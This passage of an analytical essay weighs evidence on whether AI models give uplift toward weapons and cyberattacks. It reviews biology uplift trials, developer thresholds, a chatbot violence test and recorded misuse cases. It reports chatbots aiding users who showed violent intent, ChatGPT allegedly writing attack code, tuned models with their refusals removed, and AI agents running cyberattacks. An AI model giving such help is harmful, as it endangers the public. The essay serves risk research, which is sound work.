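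Condon (2026), in *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*, counts more than 14,000 pieces of attack code for over 10,000 of the flaws from 2025. Attackers had used only about 1% of that year's flaws by the end of the year, and much of the AI-written code didn't work.

These figures support the view that lack of information is often not what limits attacks, but a low share of exploited flaws doesn't mean low harm. The Conficker worm infected about 370,000 computers through one flaw before anyone detected it. The figures may also be too low, because evidence of an attack can surface months later. Estimates of how fast exploitation is growing differ. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) says that VulnCheck recorded 10% more newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year, whereas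 Google reported that exploitations had grown by almost 100%. The two companies may be counting different things. VulnCheck's count also stops before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn.

A sudden increase in disclosures in 2026 gave researchers a better test. In April, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws, so they could search their own software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 of these firms and found that their flaw disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese firms, which could not get the model.

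Attacks did not measurably increase after the launch, even though public attack code for the 13 firms' flaws rose by about two-thirds. Both before and after the launch, the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, with no significant change relative to 26 large firms outside China. The counts are high enough to rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but too small to rule out a moderate rise.

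Mosk's result supports the view that publishing more need not mean more attacks. But the firms were publishing flaws in order to fix them, and attackers didn't have the model. The result may not hold when the information comes without a fix or the attackers have the better tool.

### Suicides after publicity about a method

Publicity about a suicide can be followed by more deaths even when the method was already common knowledge. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020) combined earlier studies that compared suicides before and after news coverage. Total suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after coverage of a celebrity's suicide. When the coverage reported the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. Coverage of suicide in general had no detectable effect.

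A study of one celebrity's suicide gives more direct evidence on whether people had only switched methods. David Fink, Julian Santaella-Tenorio and Katherine Keyes (2018) used earlier American records to predict the number of suicides in the following five months. They expected 16,849 and found 18,690, about 10% more. Suicides by the celebrity's method were 32% above the prediction, and suicides by all other methods were 3% above it. If people had only switched methods, suicides by other methods should have fallen.

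The coverage probably taught very few people anything new, but it made a known method more prominent, and some vulnerable people may have identified with the person who had died. This is close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The case is strong evidence that repeating public information can cause harm, but weak evidence about the effect of better instructions.

Liu and colleagues (2007) studied a suicide method that was new to most people in two East Asian populations. Deaths by that method rose steeply after the first publicity. Deaths by other methods did not fall enough to offset this, so the total suicide rate rose. Unemployment was also rising in those years, so some of the increase in the total probably had other causes.

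Peter Marzuk and colleagues (1994) compared US suicide figures for the year a bestselling book recommending a particular method came out with those for the year before. Deaths by that method rose by about 31%, or roughly a hundred, but total suicides did not rise significantly. The study is often read as showing that people only switched methods.

About 31,000 Americans died by suicide each year, and that number can vary by a couple of hundred through chance alone. A hundred additional deaths would have been too few to detect in that total, so the study is compatible both with people switching methods and with a real increase. Switching can also increase deaths if the new method is more often fatal, because most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

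### What the cases have in common

Four things helped the car thefts spread: they required few materials, they took little skill, many young people were willing to try, and a thief knew almost at once whether an attempt had worked. A thief who couldn't start one car could easily try another nearby.

Once somebody has published working code for a software attack, attackers need little else. They already have computers, and their motive is money. The code replaces much of the skill, and a program can try thousands of targets in a day. Before the code exists, finding and exploiting a flaw can take an expert weeks, which may help explain why attackers ignore most flaws.

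The suicide studies apply only partly to attacks, because the publicity reached many people who were already at risk, and the methods did not require scarce materials or skills.

Cases with a measured rise tend to involve many motivated people, partly because researchers can measure a rise only in something that happens often. If a better manual turned one bombing a decade into two, no before-and-after study would detect the increase.

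The table applies the four conditions to the weapons in the earlier sections.

| Condition | Printed guns | Bombs | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few materials | Partly: printers are cheap, but ammunition and some parts can be hard to get | Partly: it depends on the device and the country | No |
| Little skill | Increasingly: teenagers have made working guns | Rarely: a few people have succeeded from written sources alone | No: even trained teams with protocols have failed |
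| Many motivated people | Yes for owning a gun, no for mass killing | No | No |
| Quick success | Partly: a maker can test the gun and try again | No: practice is dangerous and attracts attention | No: the work is slow and failures are hard to explain |

Printed guns most resemble the car thefts, but mainly for people who want to own a gun. Police records fit this pattern, with a steep rise in seizures of printed guns but few shootings. Even if printing a gun became as easy as stealing a Kia, attacks would stay rare because few people want to commit a massacre.

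Biological weapons meet none of the conditions, so the car thefts are weak evidence that better explanations would lead to a wave of biological attacks. Materials and motive would still be scarce. But a tool that coached beginners and helped them work out why a step had failed would reduce the skill they needed and help them succeed sooner.

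## Experiments on whether AI helps people do dangerous tasks

An uplift trial can test whether an AI model is a tool of that kind. Researchers give everyone the same task and randomly assign each person to work with an AI model or with only the internet. Experts then score the results without knowing who had the model. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally able, so any difference in scores too big to be luck comes from the model.

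The internet-only group makes this a direct test of the argument from availability. Its members can search for any public web page, video or textbook, as Jesse Walker did. If people with the model do no better than this group, the model adds little to public information for that task. If they do better, the model was more useful than the public information anyone could have looked up.

A trial covers only part of what leads to an attack, because the researchers recruit people who agree to try and often give them the materials. In the simple model from earlier, a trial estimates the chance that someone has the skill, but not the number of attempts or the chance of getting the materials.

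### The first studies

One of the most disputed early studies had no comparison group that used only the internet. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues held a hackathon where participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. Participants asked openly malicious questions of two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The ordinary version mostly refused to answer. The other version, which the researchers had tuned to remove its refusals, gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain the virus. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would enable more people to acquire pandemic viruses, no matter how well developers had safeguarded the models.

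The hackathon showed that tuning can remove a model's refusals, but it did not show that participants learned more than they would have from a search engine, and 1a3orn criticised the study for this. The researchers replied that they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere, and that models made a complex subject easier to grasp. That may well be right, but the study had no internet-only group to test it.

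Two trials in early 2024 included a control group without AI. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams play terrorists planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly below the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above. The models had safeguards on, and their refusals hindered the teams, so the result is little evidence of how much a model without safeguards could have helped.

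The other trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The experts' version of GPT-4 was a research version that answered risky questions directly. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI described the gains as "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

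Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either result as settled, because both studies had serious limitations. Both studies also tested only written answers, without requiring participants to make anything work.

### A trial in a real laboratory

A year later, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into working experiments. One researcher described this as the reason a laboratory trial seemed necessary, in an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

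*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far on that question. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They used harmless materials to attempt five standard techniques that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them instructions, and they had to work out which supplies to ask for.

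Of the 153 participants, 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. An industry body supported by the large AI developers paid for part of the trial but had no authority over its design.

The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

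The interval is so wide because very few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference in the main result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would turn up about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. The gap was clearer among people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% to 62.5%, but that comparison excludes people who dropped out, who may have differed between the groups. The AI group also got its cells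 growing about six days sooner. None of the other tasks showed a significant difference.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 stages they tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group had reached that stage. The researchers chose the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned analysis. Still, an average benefit of fivefold or tenfold from those models looks unlikely for people like these.

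More than half of the novices in the internet group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor because it depends on clean technique and a trained eye. Five people in the group completed the whole core sequence using only public information and a good laboratory. These results are a little worrying for anyone who relies on tacit knowledge as a barrier. However, the researchers supplied the equipment and let people do the steps separately, and nobody had to set up a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention or make a dangerous virus.

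### Lack of skill or bad advice

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. That fits the tacit-knowledge explanation, since a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like. Over the weeks, the AI group lost confidence in the models, while the internet group grew more convinced that a model would have helped them.

But a trial can find that AI didn't help novices for two reasons. Perhaps the model gave good advice but the novices lacked the manual skill to follow it, in which case better models would change little. Or perhaps the advice was bad, a problem the next model may not have.

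*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to answer that question. It looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and then join them. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group asked for the right pieces but only 12 finished, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to have stopped the other 44.

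Many of those people had in fact asked for several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people began their final attempt with the right pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve of the 29 succeeded (41%), about double the 21% rate that the original coding implied. The models had often given incorrect advice about a step that required no laboratory skill.

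Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a repeat of the trial, but it is still a prediction, because they didn't test the newer models with new novices in a laboratory. Hands-on work is also still a barrier, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

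Other scientists at SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the reanalysis, go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. This is an opinion informed by about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not an experimental result, though the internet group's success with cells gives it some support.

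### Larger gains on a computer

Models of the same generation helped novices far more when the task was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people eight sets of hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices using AI got a little over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet, so their accuracy was between three and four times as high. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

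On one virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts using the internet averaged 22%. AI-assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The samples were also small. Ten people from outside the sciences did all the written tests, alternating between working with AI and without it, and another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one programming task each.

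AI gave no advantage in one of the eight sets, where participants without it scored slightly higher (58% to 53%). The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper for this set, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this spared them a search that AI would otherwise have sped up. If so, AI helped in the other sets partly by finding the right text, which Walker thought Google did just as well. The evidence is shaky, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and some models refused to answer.

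The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using AI scored 25%. The novices were evidently ignoring good answers or asking poor questions. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use the models, even if the models stayed the same.

Taken together, the two trials count against the argument from availability for written tasks but, for now, leave it mostly intact for laboratory work. The laboratory result is more relevant to making weapons, which takes physical work, whereas the result on written tasks applies better to crimes committed entirely on a computer, such as writing a fraudulent email or breaking into a network.

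### Developers' thresholds and trials

AI developers use trials like these to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be, and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

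OpenAI has a similar threshold called "High", which it applied to ChatGPT Agent because of a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says the company should not "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. Given the 3/T rule, it seems right not to rely on the absence of past attacks when the harm is very rare and very large.

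Anthropic ran a trial of the lower threshold in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the internet-only group. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave novices dangerous help, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no comparable trial for the current models of six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

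The trials in Anthropic's 2026 system cards mostly involve people with doctorates. For the April card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists to write a complete procedure for recovering a difficult but already published virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 kinds of critical error, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors and did significantly better than the six people with only the internet. None of them produced a procedure that would have worked. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable.

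People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, more than the 5.6 averaged by an earlier group using Opus 4.5. The newer model probably wasn't worse. The earlier group had four days instead of three to complete 16 hours of work, and in groups of ten, a few weak participants can change the average a lot.

The June card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant uplift in a chemical weapons exercise, but Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with only three who didn't. In a second exercise, which had the harmless purpose of protecting a crop from a disease, two of three teams led by general biologists beat all three teams led by plant-disease specialists. Every team had the model, so graders could only guess how long the work would have taken without AI. They guessed an average of 72.5 working days, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

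Anthropic repeated the crop exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, and this time the specialists did slightly better. The graders still couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Each round had only five or six teams, so the reversal means little, but both rounds suggest that the model closes much of the gap between a general biologist and a specialist. This finding matters more for the higher threshold than for the argument from availability, which is about what amateurs can do.

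Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 and 5.1 cross the lower threshold, so it treats them as if they do. It judged that neither crosses the higher one, though it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It therefore bases its safeguards against known weapons on caution as well as trial results. For Mythos Preview, it also measured uplift against the tools people had in 2023, so the result depends on that baseline.

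Many newer tests have no human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI tests from November 2026 in which the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments, invents methods for computational biology and carries out simulated laboratory work. Such tests are quicker to run than an eight-week trial and can show when a model lacks an ability altogether, but they don't measure how much more the model would help a particular person than a search engine would.

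### The test of ten chatbots

The same problem affects a widely reported test from March 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to see whether ten popular chatbots would help plan violence. Researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Their questions included clues about the user's motives, such as racist remarks.

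Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more often than they helped, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses.

The answers CCDH counted as help included where to buy weapons near a given place and maps of schools and political offices, according to CCDH slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026). A search engine or map app supplies the same information in seconds. The test had no comparison group using those tools and didn't measure whether the answers made a would-be attacker more capable, so a chatbot could fail every question and still provide no uplift.

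The CCDH slides say that plans like these often lead to real violence, but the test could not have shown this. The test is good evidence of how often safeguards worked when a child gave clear signs of meaning harm. A shop assistant who sells a knife to a boy who has just threatened his classmates has done something wrong, even if the shop next door sells knives too. A chatbot, unlike a map, can also detect the threat and try to talk the boy out of it. None of the uplift trials measured that benefit.

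### From trial results to attacks

Trials with the safeguards off, like the laboratory trial, measure what someone could get from an altered open-weight model or by tricking a protected one, while trials with them on measure what an ordinary user would get. The difference between the two may have been small in mid-2025. In Zhang's trial, about 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, though this is weaker evidence than a test of how many got past them.

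The age of the models tested is a bigger difficulty. The laboratory trial finished in August 2025, but its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. By the end of 2026 the models it tested were several generations old. If a trial finds uplift from an old model, a newer one with the same safeguards probably provides at least as much, but if it finds none, the next release may still provide some. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

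The participants also differ from attackers. They earn an hourly wage, stop when the session ends and face no risk of arrest. A committed attacker might spend a year on the same problem and get much more out of a model, but would also have to hide the work and find the materials. It isn't obvious whether, overall, these differences make the experiments overstate or understate how much AI would help an attacker. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, discusses the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real risk.

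In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and people with strong forecasting records what trial results like these imply about the risk of an outbreak. Before they saw the results, the forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, so they overestimated both the novices and the models. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double.

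These are judgements rather than measurements, and the same people had just been wrong about the trial. But a doubling would still matter a great deal for an event that could kill millions.

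## Recorded misuse of AI in attacks

The volunteers in those trials meant no harm, but police, prosecutors and researchers have also linked chatbots to a few dozen real plots and attacks. In most of the violent cases whose details are public, the attacker asked for information that a search engine would have supplied, and investigators have not shown that the answers changed the outcome. Cyberattacks are different, and recorded cases involving AI rose steeply in autumn 2026.

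### Attacks in 2025

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an American special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) describes chat logs showing that five days earlier he had asked ChatGPT about a legally sold explosive, including how much he could buy and where to get supplies on his drive from Colorado. He also asked which phones he could activate without giving personal details. Reuters' *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025) reported that, according to officials, he had tried to work out how much explosive he needed.

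A search engine would have answered nearly all of his questions, because most were about shops, laws and products on open sale. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet and had warned him against illegal activity. The chatbot probably saved him time, since he asked at least 17 questions within an hour, according to 3DTested's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel*. The article also speculates that the blast might have been smaller without ChatGPT. However, federal investigators said that not all the explosives went off as he had probably intended, and a soldier with his training may not have needed the help.

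The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the chatbot's use a "game-changer", TechSpot reported. But on the same day as that attack, Shamsud-Din Jabbar killed 14 people in New Orleans by driving a truck into a crowd, and he had prepared bombs with the help of online videos. The US Department of Justice says that the bombs did not detonate and that they matched instructions in videos a Missouri man had posted publicly. The two attackers had different training and used different materials, so their cases can't show whether chatbots help attackers more than videos do. They still show that an attacker could find step-by-step instructions without a chatbot, and that the instructions were not enough to make his bombs detonate.

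In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that the attacker had allegedly used a chatbot to produce a manifesto and a plan. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* cites Finnish court records showing that the teenager used ChatGPT to research the stabbing. A knife attack takes little technical knowledge, so the chatbot can't have made it much easier to carry out.

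The chatbot conversations in the Finnish case may have mattered in another way. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in the counter-terrorism journal of the US military academy at West Point, argues that people who dismiss chatbots as search engines assume the danger lies in a single decisive disclosure. A model that refuses to give a recipe can still resolve a doubt, correct a mistake or make someone feel their project is taken seriously, and these effects add up over a long exchange. This is plausible, especially for isolated teenagers, but the Finnish case can't confirm it, because we don't know what the attacker would have done without the conversations.

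Three days before the Finnish stabbing, a man blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives and that a second man had shipped him about 80 kilograms of a chemical for the bomb. The bomb worked, so this is a better candidate than Las Vegas for a case in which AI helped. But the chatbot did not supply the chemical, and information about this type of bomb had been public for decades.

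A car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least 11 people in November 2025. India's National Investigation Agency says that Jasir Bilal Wani, the alleged engineer of an al-Qaeda offshoot, had asked ChatGPT how to build rockets carrying explosives and tested rockets in forests in Kashmir. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) summarises the charges, though it misdates the blast to 2024. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) links the group's ChatGPT research to the explosion. The charges as summarised support a narrower claim, because the questions were about rockets and a car bomb killed the victims. Militant manuals also cover improvised rockets, so Wani could probably have found much of the same material without a chatbot, though perhaps not answers to his particular problems.

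### Cases from 2026

In February 2026, a teenager in Canada shot and killed eight people and wounded 25, in the deadliest attack of the year linked to a chatbot. McHugh (2026), in *When The AI Says To Kill*, an essay in Noema magazine, reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees had earlier wanted to tell the police about the shooter's questions relating to gun violence, but the company's leaders decided that the messages did not meet their criteria for a report. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes what appears to be the same attack and reports that the shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. Neither account identifies any information that made the shooting possible or deadlier, so the stronger criticism of OpenAI is that it did not report the messages to the police.

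In August Massachusetts prosecutors charged a teenager with murdering his family and alleged that he had used ChatGPT to create dark fantasies, according to IBTimes UK's *Massachusetts Teen Arjun Aravind Used ChatGPT to Script Chilling Gothic Murder Stories* (2026). If the allegation is true, the chatbot supplied fiction, which could have affected his state of mind but not his ability to kill. A search engine could have found him plenty of violent stories, though it would not have written new ones.

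Later in August, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack, which did not take place. Police allege that the suspect used AI in the planning but have released few details, so it isn't possible to say what the AI contributed.

McHugh also writes that somebody built a bomb in the US in 2026 with ChatGPT's help. The essay does not name the case, and the known candidates match this description poorly. In March a man allegedly left a homemade bomb outside the visitor centre of MacDill Air Force Base in Florida and tried unsuccessfully to set it off, according to the US Department of Justice's *Land O’Lakes Man Charged for Attempting to Detonate an Improvised Explosive Device*. ChatGPT was used only afterwards, for information that a search engine could also have provided. Prosecutors say that the suspect's sister asked it how to get a Chinese visa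 while helping him flee, Tampa Bay 28's *Woman used ChatGPT to help brother flee after IED placed at MacDill* reports.

Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) describes a "doomsday prepper" whose bomb-making led to the evacuation of 80 properties when police raided his home. But that article appeared in November, and McHugh was writing in the summer. McHugh probably meant the Las Vegas explosion of January 2025 and got the year wrong, since the police had announced it as the first case of its kind "on US soil". The 2026 bomb should therefore count as unconfirmed.

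### How many cases there are

The widest count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online. By 1 July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, according to the group's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026).

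A death can be "linked" to AI because the killer had used a chatbot, even if the victim would have died anyway. The totals also depend heavily on who is counting. McHugh cites a public database that lists only 19 deaths connected to AI use from January 2025 to July 2026, although the Canadian shooting and the Delhi bomb together killed at least that many.

*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, found at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI between the start of 2025 and late October 2026. It covered only Europe and North America.

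For comparison, ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counts 74 attacks and disrupted plots in the United States in 2025. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union that year. Even if all eleven of ICCT's plots dated from 2025, they would equal only about 9% of the combined 119 incidents. The three organisations define their cases differently, so the comparison is very rough, but it suggests that recorded AI use is still the exception.

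CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* fits the sceptical view, predicting that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described terrorists' adoption of generative AI as slow and piecemeal, with a relatively limited impact. Much of the use it recorded was for propaganda.

### Boko Haram

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram for a study that the University of Cambridge published in 2026. Both of the group's main factions were using AI for help with weapons, tactics, security and reviews of past missions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ICCT reports that members used chatbots to make their explosive devices more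 powerful, and that jihadist groups were giving regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI.

Unlike a lone attacker asking where to buy supplies, an organised group has weapons, people to try out the advice and a reason to come back with more questions. Stenersen had found that online bomb courses suffered because the instructor could disappear, and a chatbot removes that problem. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), however, Juelich emphasises that AI may so far be helping such groups only with planning attacks and troubleshooting, and she acknowledges the limits of her research. She relies on what former members remember and chose to tell her, which is good evidence that the group used AI but weaker evidence that its attacks improved.

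One faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen of them died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

### Chemical and biological attacks

No AI-assisted chemical or biological attack had been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. Some of Juelich's interviewees said their group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, but she found the group's use of AI "remains conventional".

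The nearest case is a plot that police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up in November 2025. A doctor from Hyderabad had allegedly turned his flat into a laboratory to make the poison ricin, directed by a handler from the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) reports that he had used search engines and at least one chatbot to research ingredients and suppliers. Investigators concluded that he had not managed to isolate any ricin.

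He seems to have used the chatbot much as he used the search engines. He also had a medical education, a place to work and an organisation behind him, and still got stuck on the practical part. Alexe cites an Indian assessment of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, mainly because the plotters made crude and impure material. Given that history, another failure was to be expected with or without AI, so his failure is weak evidence about whether a newer model could have got him past the point where he got stuck.

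### Why cyberattacks are different

In July 2026 a 15-year-old in Japan faced charges over an attack on Bandai Namco Filmworks, an anime company. IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reports that the teenager allegedly used ChatGPT to develop the attack software, which disrupted the company's streaming service and deleted 46,812 accounts. A search engine could have found tutorials and perhaps ready-made tools, but it would not have written a custom program. We don't know how well the teenager could already program, so we can't say that the attack depended on ChatGPT. Still, ChatGPT allegedly produced the weapon itself, which no chatbot did in Las Vegas or Pirkkala.

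In the simple model, the chance of getting the materials for a software attack is close to 1. The attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a program, and an AI model can write the program. The attacker doesn't have to buy chemicals, risk neighbours noticing a smell or be in the same country as the victim.

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, so it can run a command and use the result to select the next step. A would-be bomber who gets advice from a chatbot still has to find the ingredients, do the work and find out why it failed. When an agent's attack code fails, the computer usually returns an error message, and the agent can change the code and try again within seconds. A lack of hands-on skill held back the novices in the laboratory trial, but that skill has no close equivalent in a cyberattack because the whole task takes place on computers.

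The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested how far AI agents could get in a simulated attack with 32 steps. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed 17 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5, according to *Guardrails Under Test*. Kimi K3's developer released its weights on 27 July 2026, so attackers can now run it too. The simulation had no security staff to notice an intruder and respond, so the scores probably overstate how well the models would do in a real attack.

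Agents can also raise the number of attempts. Suppose a criminal working by hand can attack ten companies a month and succeeds against one in a hundred, which is about one break-in every ten months. If agents attack 1,000 companies a month with the same success rate, there will be ten break-ins a month, even though the criminal has no new information and each attack is no more likely to succeed. The argument from availability can therefore be right that the information was already available but wrong that AI adds no harm.

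### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

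That last finding is somewhat reassuring, but less than it may seem, because many organisations don't follow good security practice. Some of them escaped in the past because no attacker got round to them, and they lose that protection when attempting an attack takes little effort.

*Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure, such as power, water and transport, around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

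These reports are the strongest sign so far that AI is adding to real attacks, but they don't measure how much. Japan's figure counts reports rather than attacks, and a single break-in at a firm that stores data for others can lead to many reports. AI's involvement in many of the breaches is suspected rather than confirmed. The number of published software flaws also more than doubled in 2026, and attacks tend to be more common when working attack code is published, so attackers might have been busier that autumn even without AI agents. But AI found many of those flaws, so it would probably still have contributed to the attacks that way.

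The British and American agencies have inside knowledge of many attacks and say that AI was involved. Three sources in different countries reached similar conclusions within a few weeks, so a change in reporting habits is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What incident records miss

Chat logs are better evidence than the bomb manuals that investigators used to find on suspects' shelves, because they show what someone asked and when, not just what they owned. Investigators may find a log on a seized phone or ask the AI company for it, as in Las Vegas. But if someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company keeps a record of the conversation. Police never identify most hackers, let alone examine their computers. The evidence that does exist comes late, so a prosecution in 2026 often involves what someone did with a 2025 model.

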